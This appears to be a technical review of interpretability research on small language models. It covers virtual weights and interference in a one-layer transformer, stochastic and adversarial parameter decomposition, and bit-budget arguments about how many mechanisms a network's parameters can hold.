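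Most virtual weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger takes a lot of text. A quick formula exists only for virtual weights that lead directly to output scores. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness for a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, using a billion tokens, and for the virtual weights in a few worked examples.

### How "IN" promotes "utions"

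In one example, the text contains the word ACETYLCHOLINE, written in capitals as in the title of a scientific paper. Given the text up to "IN", the model should predict "E". Three paths contribute to the scores for the next token: the direct path from the current token and its position, the attention path, and the MLP path. The direct path ranks "Mrs" first, the attention path "ely", and the MLP path "ATION", which would give the nonexistent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model predicts "E" because all three paths give it a fairly high score.

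The largest virtual weight from "IN" goes to the output score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so this weight can only raise the loss. Turner and colleagues see no reason for it to be large if training could set each virtual weight separately. But the model has to produce all 4,096 virtual weights from "IN" with a single vector of 256 numbers, so a vector that gives the right continuations high scores may also give one to "utions".

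The error has little effect, because other paths lower the score of "utions". The virtual weight from "IN" to "utions" is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN". The top continuations are all in capitals when ranked by effectiveness instead of size, with "T" first and "E" second. The two rankings differ because effectiveness varies far more than size. Among the virtual weights from "IN", the median size is about a third of the largest, while the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

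The largest virtual weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, for example, they lead to pieces of Chinese characters. Ranking by effectiveness does not always separate helpful virtual weights from harmful ones. A feature for the ends of words in French and other European languages has large virtual weights to tokens in Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moves those down, but some of the most harmful virtual weights remain among the helpful ones.

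The importance of a connection can also depend on other connections. One feature responds mainly to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive virtual weights from the input come from positions in the text rather than the line-break token. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel, leaving at most about 30% of the input needed to activate the feature. The signal that the text is code comes through attention and is about equally strong for line breaks and other blank characters. When the current token is one of these other characters, a strong negative virtual weight from it usually keeps the feature off. These negative weights were among the most effective and helpful virtual weights, but a list of the largest positive ones would omit them.

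### Counting the helpful connections

To find out how many virtual weights the model needs, Turner and colleagues removed them, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% by 0.011, and removing 85% by 0.07. The complete model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of guessing all tokens with equal probability, so by this measure removing 85% of the virtual weights erases about 1.4% of what the model has learned.

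The remaining 15% are 50 million virtual weights, 17 times the model's parameter count. Keeping only 1% of all the virtual weights, about as many as the model has parameters, makes its predictions much worse.

The random sample gives a second estimate. In it, 47.6% of virtual weights had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million in the whole model. Total helpfulness was concentrated in a much smaller group:

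| Virtual weights kept | Share of all | Approximate number | Per original parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All with positive average helpfulness | 47.6% | 158 million | 55 |
| The most effective, at a cost of 0.01 nats | 30% | 99 million | 34 |
| The most effective, at a cost of 0.07 nats | 15% | 50 million | 17 |
| Enough for 99% of total helpfulness | 13.6% | 45 million | 16 |
| Enough for 90% of total helpfulness | 2.43% | 8 million | 2.8 |

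By each of these counts, the useful virtual weights outnumber the original parameters. Even at 32 bits per parameter, the model has less than one bit of storage for each of the 158 million virtual weights.

The 47.6% figure is weak evidence that so many connections have a function. About 13% of the sample had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. A connection with a small, arbitrary effect would be helpful about half the time by chance, so many of the helpful ones may be accidental too. Turner and colleagues report that tens of percent remain when they count only connections whose helpfulness is statistically distinguishable from zero. More measurement can establish that such an effect is real, but not that it is part of anything the model learned to do.

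The size of the effects is stronger evidence. Helpful and harmful virtual weights were similar in number in the sample, but total helpfulness was about 13 times total harm. In a separate sample of 1,111 virtual weights, chosen to include more of the extremes, only helpful ones reached the highest levels of effectiveness. In each of the six families, the most effective helpful virtual weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Training evidently removes harmful connections that strongly affect the predictions and leaves many of the weaker ones in place.

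The count of 8 million is therefore harder to attribute to chance than the count of 158 million, but it is less precise because it depends on about 190 virtual weights in the sample. Nobody has kept only those 8 million and tested the resulting model. The pruning experiment removed many virtual weights together, but it ranked them by effectiveness rather than helpfulness, because measuring the helpfulness of all 331 million would have taken too much computation.

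### Whether another description would be shorter

Turner and colleagues hoped that removing interference would leave a small set of connections that people could read like a program. They think they failed because they described the model using the wrong set of units to connect (the wrong basis). The same computation can require many connections in one basis and few in another.

One example is the rule that tokens which end words lead to tokens which begin new ones. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, connecting every ending directly to every beginning takes a million virtual weights, all of which could be helpful. Adding one unit for "a word has ended" and another for "a word begins" reduces the number to 2,001: one from each ending to the first unit, one between the units, and one from the second unit to each beginning. If much of the model's computation has this form, the millions of helpful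 virtual weights are repetitions of far fewer rules.

This explanation fits the low rank of the tables, but nobody has found the better basis. Low rank doesn't guarantee that one exists, because a table of rank 256 could mix all its inputs in ways that no short list of rules describes. Several of the transcoder's features respond to unrelated things, and the correction for its errors contains some of the MLP's computation, which the virtual weights don't include. Turner and colleagues suspect that the attention heads, which they did not split up, also have several unrelated functions.

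They doubt that a better way of scoring the same virtual weights would make the model much sparser. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give a reason to keep looking for one in *Matryoshka attribution*. They argue that scoring connections one at a time ignores the effect of removing several together, such as two that cancel out. They repeated the toy experiment with 128 features, except that they froze the matrix that compresses the features at its starting values. They then trained a ranking of the virtual weights so that the top ones would work well together however many were kept. This ranking gave better results than the simple measures from the original toy study, and removing the lowest-ranked virtual weights made the network more accurate than keeping them all. They did not compare the ranking with the effectiveness score, and the toy network has only 16,384 virtual weights.

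The counts also come from a single small model. It trained on about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. More training might have replaced some of its separate associations between tokens with general rules, or added more associations. The model has only one layer, so it can't have connections between features in different layers, as a deeper model would. Measuring effectiveness and helpfulness in a deeper model would also take a great deal of computation.

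Even in this model, changing the parameters usually can't remove one virtual weight without altering others, so a virtual weight is not a separate piece of the network. Setting one entry of a rank-256 table to zero usually produces a table of rank 257, but a 256-dimensional stream limits the table to rank 256.

One way around this is to train networks that have few connections from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, force most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training. Each remaining connection is a parameter, so there can't be more connections than parameters, and researchers can remove each one individually. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes tests that remove single connections and, much like effectiveness and helpfulness, measure the change in the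 predictions and the loss. But Gao and colleagues found that sparser weights make the model less capable, although larger models improve the trade-off. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, in which the small circuits extracted from such models did not always match the computation the models performed.

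## Weights split into components that add up to them

Unlike virtual weights, the parts that parameter decomposition finds are pieces of the parameters themselves. All the weights of a network, written as one long list, form a vector θ. The aim is to find components P₁ to P_C, each a vector of the same length, such that

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Removing a component then means subtracting it from the weights.

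There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so Braun and colleagues also require that each component be simple and that only a few be needed on any one input. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single component, since it equals θ and no other component would be needed on any input.

### Three versions of the method

The first version, from January 2025, is called attribution-based parameter decomposition. On each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs a reduced network built from only the components with the largest estimated effects. Training adjusts the components until the reduced network gives the same output as the original. Other terms in the training loss keep the sum of the components close to θ and the rank of each component low.

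Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they knew. One network compresses 40 features into 10 dimensions and has a column of weights for each feature. The components matched the directions of these columns almost perfectly, but were about 6% too small. In the network that computes 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons, the method found a component for every ReLU, though some components also contained part of a second ReLU. Randomly switching off half the components usually changed the output little, as long as the components for the features present stayed on.

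This version was impractical for larger networks. Each component was as large as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input should use, a number nobody knows for a language model. Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of how important a component is.

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced these large components with rank-one subcomponents of single matrices, which take far less memory. Instead of gradient estimates, they used small trained networks to give each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. During training, the method multiplies every subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, called a mask, and penalises any change in the output. The lower a subcomponent's importance, the further the mask can shrink it, down to zero when g is 0. Another penalty pushes every importance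 towards 0, so only subcomponents that the network needs on that input should keep a high one. The method recovered the known mechanisms of the earlier toy networks and of two harder ones.

Random masks rarely include the most damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues found in 2026 that a decomposition trained on random masks alone could do much worse when they searched for harmful masks. Their new version, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore trains on both random masks and masks optimised to change the output as much as possible. It also adds a remainder, whose importance is always 0, to each matrix's subcomponents so that they sum exactly to the original matrix.

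The 2026 version also addresses a problem with using rank to measure simplicity. A small ping pong network with 64 rank-one circuits in layers of 21 neurons illustrates the problem. The circuits form groups of eight that share starting or target neurons, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition could therefore return eight subcomponents instead of 64 without needing more of them on any input. To discourage this, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of times a subcomponent is important. The penalty for a subcomponent important 1,000 times is 1,000 × log₂ 1,001, or about 9,967, while the total penalty for two important 500 times each is about 8,969.

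### What the description length measures

The preference for few and simple components comes from a code. For each input, Braun and colleagues imagine writing down which components the network used and how strongly. With C components to choose from, naming one takes log₂ C bits. Recording an attribution, the estimated effect on the output, takes another α bits. A component whose matrices have a total rank of r counts as r rank-one pieces, each with its own attribution, so each active component costs

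log₂ C + αr bits.

For example, suppose there are 1,024 components and α is 8. Describing an active rank-one component takes 10 + 8 = 18 bits, so describing two takes 36. Merging them into one rank-two component reduces this to 10 + 16 = 26 bits. But the merged component takes 26 bits even on inputs that use only one of the original two, which would take 18 bits by itself. Merging therefore shortens the description only if the network uses both on more than 44% of the inputs where it uses either. The value of α determines how finely the code divides the network. If α is 0, the shortest description has a single component containing everything, and if α is very large, every component has rank one.

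The mechanistic description length counts the bits needed to tell someone who already has the list of components which ones the network used on each input. It leaves out the bits needed to write the list, so it differs from the joint description length of the components. Doubling the number of components adds only one bit for each active component, so this measure hardly limits how many components there can be.

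In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why the code length should depend on rank. If a component has one attribution, recording it takes α bits whatever the component's rank, so the merged component in the example would take 18 bits instead of 26. One of the researchers replied that the code records a separate attribution for each rank-one piece, but admitted that this part of the argument was unsatisfying. The recipient has no obvious use for the separate numbers, since their sum is enough to decide which components to switch on. Without the factor r, however, a single component containing the whole network would always give the shortest description. The reader suggested that low rank could instead be a reasonable requirement in its own right.

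In the 2026 paper, rank has a clearer role in a similar code that groups subcomponents into larger components. This code has two kinds of recipient. One receives descriptions of a whole dataset and needs only the names of the active components, because the list of components is sent once and adds a negligible amount to the total length. The other receives the description of a single input and needs the matrices themselves, which take more numbers to write out if their rank is higher. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the resulting groups, because most subcomponents already made sense individually.

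Braun and colleagues call their training loss a proxy because gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of active components or their rank. Both change in whole steps, so they have no useful gradient. The method instead keeps a fixed number of components, those with the largest attributions, and replaces rank with a smooth function of each matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix acts in different directions.

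Bushnaq and colleagues also note that the code describes the weights the network uses on an input, whereas researchers want a short description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps. A few simple components could still interact in complicated ways. Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a component's computation is.

### How many rank-one pieces a matrix can have

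A matrix of rank r can be written as a sum of r rank-one matrices and no fewer. Standard methods such as singular value decomposition produce r pieces, but a matrix can also be split into more. For example, the toy network that arranges five features in a pentagon has a 2 by 5 weight matrix of rank two. Keeping one column and setting the others to zero gives a rank-one matrix, and the five matrices made this way add up to the original. Braun and colleagues' method found these five pieces, one for each feature.

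A d by d matrix has d² entries, so at most d² matrices of that size can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Rank-one matrices can reach this limit, because a matrix with a single nonzero entry has rank one and there are d² places for that entry. For d = 768, the limit is 589,824 linearly independent components, while the rank of the matrix is at most 768. For a whole network, the limit is the total number of weights.

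A decomposition can contain more pieces than this, but some will be redundant. Suppose P₁ = P₂ + P₃. Subtracting P₁ from the weights then gives the same network as subtracting both P₂ and P₃, so if the network fails, the test can't show whether it needed P₁ or the other two. Braun and colleagues expect real mechanisms to stay within the limit because they accept Bushnaq and Mendel's argument that mechanisms can't be overcomplete in parameter space.

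### Why invented components should fail

Components can be linearly independent and still have nothing to do with how the network works. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with a decomposition that is really a lookup table. It has one low-rank component for each training input, built to produce the right output on that input and marked as important only there. A final component equals θ minus the sum of the others, so the components add up exactly to θ, and each input needs only one of them. But they can be built without studying how the network works, and they don't show how it would handle a new input.

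A lookup table can meet the requirement that components add up to θ, because the final component absorbs any mismatch, but free ablation rules it out. Free ablation requires the output on each input to stay the same whether the unimportant components are off, on or partly on, in any combination. In a lookup table, switching on the components for a few other inputs would add unrelated weights and ruin the output. The sum still matters because it means that switching on every component gives exactly θ, so the test covers the whole range between the original network and the few components marked as important.

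Free ablation should also prevent a decomposition from splitting one real mechanism into many narrow ones. Suppose a mechanism acts on a two-dimensional space, and a decomposition divides it into 100 slices, each suited to inputs in one direction. Using only the matching slice for each input would reproduce the mechanism's output. But when the masks switch on some of the other 99, the output becomes too large and points in the wrong direction. Transcoders have no such test, and enlarging their dictionaries often splits a general feature into several more specific ones.

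### A language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the adversarial version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which contain about 28 million weights, into 38,912 subcomponents, or 9,728 per layer. They left the embedding table whole. Writing out the subcomponents takes about 121 million numbers, more than four times as many as the original matrices.

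At the end of training, 9,972 subcomponents were still in use, meaning that their average importance was above one millionth. On average, 205 had an importance above 0 at each token. Many have a recognisable role. Key matrices help determine what a token attends to. In the second layer, one subcomponent of a key matrix responds to the word "it", and another responds mainly to punctuation and spaces. Two others together direct attention to recent tokens in several heads at once.

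The decomposition uses one subcomponent for about every 2,800 weights. The method allows more subcomponents than a matrix's rank, but the total in use is smaller than the combined rank of the matrices, which can be as high as 24 × 768 = 18,432. In the second layer's query matrix, which can have a rank of 768, only 15 subcomponents stayed in use. Unused subcomponents and the remainder make up the rest of that matrix.

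The quality of the predictions depends on which subcomponents stay on:

| Weights used | Loss | Share of the original training needed for this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainders | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
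| Each subcomponent multiplied by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the 205 or so important subcomponents at each token, the model predicts text about as well as the original model did after 12% of its training. The loss is lower with random masks, which leave the other subcomponents partly on, so those subcomponents still contribute to the predictions even though their importance is 0.

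The decomposition failed when Bushnaq and colleagues searched longer for harmful masks. The search could not switch off any component with an importance of 1, and it had to use the same mask for all 128 texts in a batch. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would produce a divergence of at most 10.8, so the two longest searches made the predictions worse than uniform guessing.

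Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness than this, but they argue that a good decomposition doesn't have to work under every possible mask. In the hand-built networks that compute in superposition, inactive circuits produce a little noise, most of which cancels out. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each shift an output by 0.001, up or down at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1. If a search switches off every circuit that pushes the output down, the remaining 5,000 or so shift it by about 5. A decomposition that identified every circuit correctly could therefore still fail this test. They don't know how much robustness is enough, so it's unclear how much of the failure is due to the decomposition and how much to the test.

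The decomposition might also rely on information from outside the model. Judging by its published dimensions, the network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, some 19 times as many as the 24 matrices contain. If the output depended on the exact choice of masks, this network could do part of the computation by choosing them. Free ablation guards against this too, since it requires the output to stay the same under many different masks. But the longer searches showed that the model's robustness is limited, which limits this safeguard.

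The number of subcomponents in use barely depended on how many the researchers supplied. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once in a million tokens. By contrast, the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

The subcomponents themselves varied much more between runs than their number did. Bushnaq and colleagues ran the decomposition from different random starts and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one from another run. On a scale where identical subcomponents score 1, the average similarity was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. When they compared only the directions that subcomponents read from or write to, the scores were about 0.5, while transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.6 to 0.8. The researchers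 suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, in which case there may be no single correct list of its mechanisms.

A subcomponent also may not correspond to exactly one mechanism. A mechanism that spans several matrices needs at least one subcomponent in each, so there can be more subcomponents than mechanisms. There can also be fewer, because some subcomponents seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. In an online discussion of the work, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. The two subcomponents that direct attention to recent tokens are close to this case, since they are important on 97% and nearly 100% of tokens.

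### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

All three versions of the method assume that a network's weights are the sum of its mechanisms. Braun and colleagues call this assumption parameter linearity, and say that only experiments can show whether it holds for networks larger than toy models.

A researcher who doubts the assumption gives an example with three features in a plane, their directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose a layer multiplies every vector in the plane by 5. The obvious component for feature A reads along A's direction and writes five times the result along the same direction, and the components for B and C do the same for theirs. But these three components add up to a matrix that multiplies every vector by 7.5 instead of 5. Shrinking each component by a third corrects the sum, but when only A is present, its component then supplies only 3.3 of the required 5. The components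 for B and C must supply the other 1.7, so an input with one feature needs all three components.

The three components are linearly independent, so the problem isn't that there are too many of them. Parameter decomposition would return the whole matrix as one component, which the researcher agrees is correct. The layer treats every direction in the plane alike, and no change to its weights can remove its effect on A without changing its effect on B or C.

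Neurons shared by several mechanisms pose a more serious difficulty. A ReLU neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs, so removing one mechanism's weights can push the neuron's total input across zero and change what another mechanism does. Two of the toy networks that these methods successfully decomposed avoid this difficulty because each of their weights belongs to only one component.

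Some networks with shared neurons satisfy the assumption. In Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction, each weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit, and inactive circuits add only noise as long as errors stay small. But nobody has shown that a trained language model is built this way.

Mechanisms could also be separable without adding up. If a network has mechanisms A, B and C, one setting of the weights might remove only A, another only B, and a third both A and B. Parameter linearity also requires the weight change that removes both to equal the sum of the changes that remove each one separately. If it doesn't, parameter decomposition could miss real mechanisms or merge them.

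The most direct evidence for the assumption comes from removing particular memories. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026), decompose only the part of a model that handles chosen inputs and leave everything else in one high-rank component. Extracting a smaller model that handles only CSS, a language for styling web pages, from the four-layer model took about 7% of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a 12-layer model, they removed or rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on how the model handled other inputs, as parameter linearity predicts. However, a memorised sequence is probably among the easiest mechanisms to separate, because few other inputs depend on it.

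## What the limits imply for counting mechanisms

The helpful virtual weights in the one-layer transformer outnumber its parameters by up to 55 to one, while parameter decomposition found only one subcomponent for every 2,800 weights in the four-layer model. To judge whether either number is too high or too low, we need to know how many bits each part adds to what the others already specify, and compare the total with the number of bits the weights can hold.

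### The budget rule

Suppose a network has P parameters, each holding β bits of content. If its mechanisms are independent and each takes b bits on average to specify, then n of them take nb bits, which must fit into the weights. The network can therefore hold at most

βP/b

mechanisms. A network with a million parameters and 3.6 bits per parameter has a budget of 3.6 million bits. That is enough for 360,000 birthplaces at 10 bits each, or for 36,000 mechanisms at 100 bits each.

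Researchers know the number of parameters, P, exactly, but they have to decide whether to include the embedding table. The only proven limit on β, the number of bits a network can hold per parameter, is the number of bits used to store each weight. In experiments, networks trained on random facts and random text held roughly two to four bits per parameter, depending on their shape. In tests by Morris and colleagues, one-layer models held between 2.9 and 4.2 bits per parameter, and the widest held the least.

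Applying these values to computation is an assumption, because none of the capacity experiments measured β for computation. A network that recites random text only has to recall it, but mechanisms that use one another's results may need spare capacity to stop noise from building up, which would make β lower.

The number of bits needed to specify a mechanism, b, is usually the least certain of the three quantities. It is easy to calculate for a birthplace, because we know how many towns there were to choose from, but nobody has a list of alternatives for the circuit that closes a bracket. The number of bits also depends on how precisely the network has to specify the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that frequently used subcomponents need more precision, because their rounding errors affect more tokens. If the damage grows with the square of the rounding error, each doubling in frequency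 adds half a bit to every number in the subcomponent. For a subcomponent with 1,536 numbers, that is 768 bits, so a network has room for more rare mechanisms than common ones.

A similar rule appears in theories of why larger models perform better. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) assumes that knowledge and skills come in separate units, called quanta, which a network either learns or doesn't. If each unit takes C parameters, a network with N parameters learns about N/C of them, starting with the most useful. At β bits per parameter, each unit takes βC bits. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) points out that a parameter count can overestimate or underestimate a network's real capacity, because different models may use different numbers of digits per parameter.

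The training data can set a lower limit than the weights do. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the theory of quanta to training with limited text and concludes that the number of skills a model learns depends on both its parameters and the amount of unique text. For example, in the 98 million tokens used to train the one-layer transformer, a skill needed once in a million tokens came up only about 98 times, which may be too few to learn it. The budget is therefore a maximum, and a network may stay well below it.

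### Ten million bits for the one-layer transformer

The transformer in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* has 2.9 million parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store about 10 million bits, or 0.07 bits for each of the roughly 158 million virtual weights that help on average. Specifying the sign of one virtual weight takes one bit, so training can't have set all these signs independently.

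A higher β doesn't change this conclusion. At 32 bits per parameter, these weights could hold at most 93 million bits. Including the transcoder's own numbers raises the limit to only 144 million bits.

The result is less clear for the most helpful 2.43% of virtual weights, which account for 90% of total helpfulness. There are about 8 million of them, so the budget allows 1.3 bits each, enough for independent signs but with little left for sizes. At two bits per parameter, as in the experiments on invented facts, the budget would be only 5.8 million bits, and the signs would no longer fit. Morris and colleagues measured 2.9 bits per parameter for a 16-bit, one-layer model of the same width, which would be just enough for the signs.

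Choosing which connections matter takes more information than choosing their signs. Specifying which 8 million of 331 million connections matter takes about 55 million bits, five times the budget. The model could have learned that selection one connection at a time only if each parameter held about 19 bits. Otherwise, most of the pattern must come from something the connections have in common. For example, the same rule might apply to many tokens, or connections between frequent tokens might matter more because the model uses them more often.

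### Ten thousand bits for each subcomponent

The 24 matrices that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed contain 28 million weights. At 3.6 bits each, these weights can hold about 100 million bits, or about 10,000 for each of the 9,972 subcomponents in use. A subcomponent of an attention matrix consists of 1,536 numbers, and one of an MLP matrix consists of 3,840. If the bits were divided equally among the subcomponents, there would be about 6.5 bits per number in attention and 2.6 in the MLPs.

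An MLP subcomponent written with 16-bit numbers takes about 61,000 bits, six times its share of the budget, so the 9,972 subcomponents would not fit at full precision. Compressed language models can still work at a precision similar to the lower one that would fit, so all the subcomponents could plausibly be independent.

Each layer has the same number of weights and so the same budget of bits, but from first to last the layers use 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 subcomponents. The budget per subcomponent therefore ranges from about 6,900 bits in the first layer to 30,000 in the second. The number of available bits does not explain this difference, so either the layers do different kinds of work or the method divided some of them more finely than others.

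Ten thousand bits is also a lot for a single mechanism. It would be enough to store the birthplaces of a thousand people, and the whole budget would be enough for ten million. A subcomponent could therefore contain many small mechanisms without exceeding its share.

### Three different counts

The number of mechanisms in a network may mean the number of parts a method lists, the number of independent mechanisms, or the number the network uses on one input. The budget limits only the number of independent mechanisms. A method can list as many parts as its designers allow, and the number a network can use at once depends mainly on interference.

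In the four-layer model, the method produced a list of 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 stayed in use and about 205 were important at each token. The number of independent mechanisms is unknown. The one-layer transformer has 331 million virtual weights, but a single prediction involves few of them. For example, 21 million connect tokens and positions directly to output scores, but only the 8,192 from the current token and its position contribute at any point in the text.

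Shared structure affects the counts in different ways. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) measures independence by counting the separate small changes to a network's predictions that a mechanism allows. For each of the 12,769 questions in addition modulo 113, the network gives probabilities to 113 answers, and 112 of these can vary freely because they must sum to 1. A table with a separate entry for each question therefore allows 12,769 × 112 = 1,430,128 independent changes. A shared rule that depends only on how far a proposed answer is from the correct one allows 112. Both can make exactly the same predictions, so the number of independent changes depends on how the network computes as well as on what it computes. On any one question, the table uses a single entry, while the rule uses all its parts.

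Redundancy increases the number of parts but not the number of independent mechanisms. Lžičař proves that duplicating a parameter, or adding one that has no effect, leaves the number of independent changes the same. Redundancy also complicates tests that remove parts. If two parts do the same job, removing either one may have no effect, although the network needs at least one of them. Bushnaq and colleagues count two parts that cancel each other out as both important, although the network may need neither.

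The number of parts a network uses for a task can also depend on chance. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) compares ten training runs of one language model that differ only in their random seed. In one run, a single attention head was enough to carry the answer to a task. In another, the smallest sufficient set had five heads, although the two models had similar accuracy (99% and 97%). Good performance on a task therefore doesn't determine how many parts a network uses for it. These head counts are not counts of mechanisms, because a head can do several jobs.

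All three counts depend on how much error is acceptable. In the one-layer transformer, the effectiveness of virtual weights varies by ten orders of magnitude. Turner and colleagues found no gap between effective and ineffective weights, so the number that count as useful depends on how much extra loss a researcher accepts. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest rating each subcomponent's importance on a sliding scale instead of as nearly yes-or-no, so that researchers could choose between shorter and more accurate descriptions of the same input.

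Tolerance for error also affects how many mechanisms a network can hold. *Circuits in Superposition* (2024), Bushnaq and Mendel's post on hand-built networks, calculates that circuits in a single layer need a quarter as many parameters if they tolerate twice as much noise. Lžičař's count, by contrast, is sensitive to very small imperfections. If a network shares a rule almost perfectly, tiny differences between questions can greatly increase the number of independent changes. Lžičař therefore recommends measuring the size of the additional changes, which remains stable when the sharing is only approximate.

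The choice of basis can change what counts as one mechanism. Olah and colleagues give the example of a network that must double two features using only one dimension. It can represent one feature by positive numbers and the other by negative numbers, and double both with a single weight of 2. The count is two if we count tasks, one if we count weights, and four if we count virtual weights, two of which are interference. The second doubling needs no extra bits, so adding the bits needed for each would overestimate the total. Olah and colleagues suspect that combining mechanisms is often more like taking the largest of their weights than adding them.

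Even when mechanisms share no weights, it may be unclear where one ends and the next begins. A reader of *Circuits in Superposition* asked what distinguishes two small networks in series from one deeper network. The weights take the same number of bits either way, so we can't use a bit budget to tell them apart.

### When there are more parts than parameters

A list with more parts than the network has parameters can still be accurate. With the correction for the transcoder's errors, the 331 million virtual weights exactly reproduce the one-layer transformer's predictions. Lists for large models will likely be much longer. Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. A billion features on each side of a connection would give 10^18 virtual weights, or a million for every weight in a model with a trillion parameters.

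A budget can disprove a claim that parts are independent. For example, it rules out the claim that the one-layer transformer learned all 158 million helpful connections separately, but the list of connections could still be correct as a list of dependent parts.

Bushnaq and Mendel conclude in *Circuits in Superposition* that mechanisms can't outnumber parameters, but this also depends on how many bits each mechanism requires. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the budget rule would allow 3.6 independent one-bit mechanisms for every parameter.

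A network can't make more independent small changes to its predictions than it has parameters, because every such change comes from changing the parameters. Lžičař's count therefore can't exceed the number of parameters. With the transcoder held fixed, at most 2.9 million of the one-layer transformer's virtual weights can vary independently, however many bits each parameter has. This limit doesn't prevent a network from storing more than one fact per parameter, because changing a stored fact may require a large change to many weights.

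### When the parts fit the budget

Parts of a network can fit within the limits without being mechanisms. For example, singular value decomposition would split the four-layer model's matrices into at most 18,432 rank-one pieces, which together contain no more information than the matrices themselves. It would work equally well on the random matrices of an untrained network.

Lžičař's experiments call for similar caution. Ordinary networks trained on addition modulo 5, 7 and 11 allowed 100, 294 and 1,210 independent changes, exactly as the formula for a table predicts. When Lžičař permitted only changes that treated all questions alike, the counts for the same networks fell to 4, 6 and 10, as the formula for a shared rule predicts. But for the two smaller problems, untrained networks gave the same counts. The counts therefore reflect which changes Lžičař permitted, and do not show whether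 a network learned a table or a rule.

Bushnaq and colleagues also say that reproducing a model's output is necessary but not sufficient for a correct decomposition. A stronger test compares the proposed parts with wrong parts of the same size. Lžičař tried this on small transformers built by Tracr, a program that translates written instructions into weights. The networks checked whether a token was "b" and the one before it was "a". Because Tracr had built them, Lžičař knew which pair of directions in the residual stream carried each intermediate result.

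Lžičař removed the correct pair of directions, recorded how the outputs changed, and tested how well small adjustments along a candidate pair could account for this change on inputs not used for fitting. The correct pair had essentially no error at any of the four intermediate steps, as expected, because removing it had caused the change. Pairs belonging to other parts of the program had relative errors of at least 0.67. But the best of 500 random pairs had errors of only 0.009 to 0.058, depending on the step. A researcher who tried many candidates and kept the best could therefore find a wrong pair that fits almost perfectly.

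The test's result also depends on where and how researchers apply it. At the final output, all 500 random pairs did as well as the correct one. At three of the four intermediate steps, the correct pair lost its advantage when Lžičař mixed the two directions in each pair freely instead of adjusting each separately.
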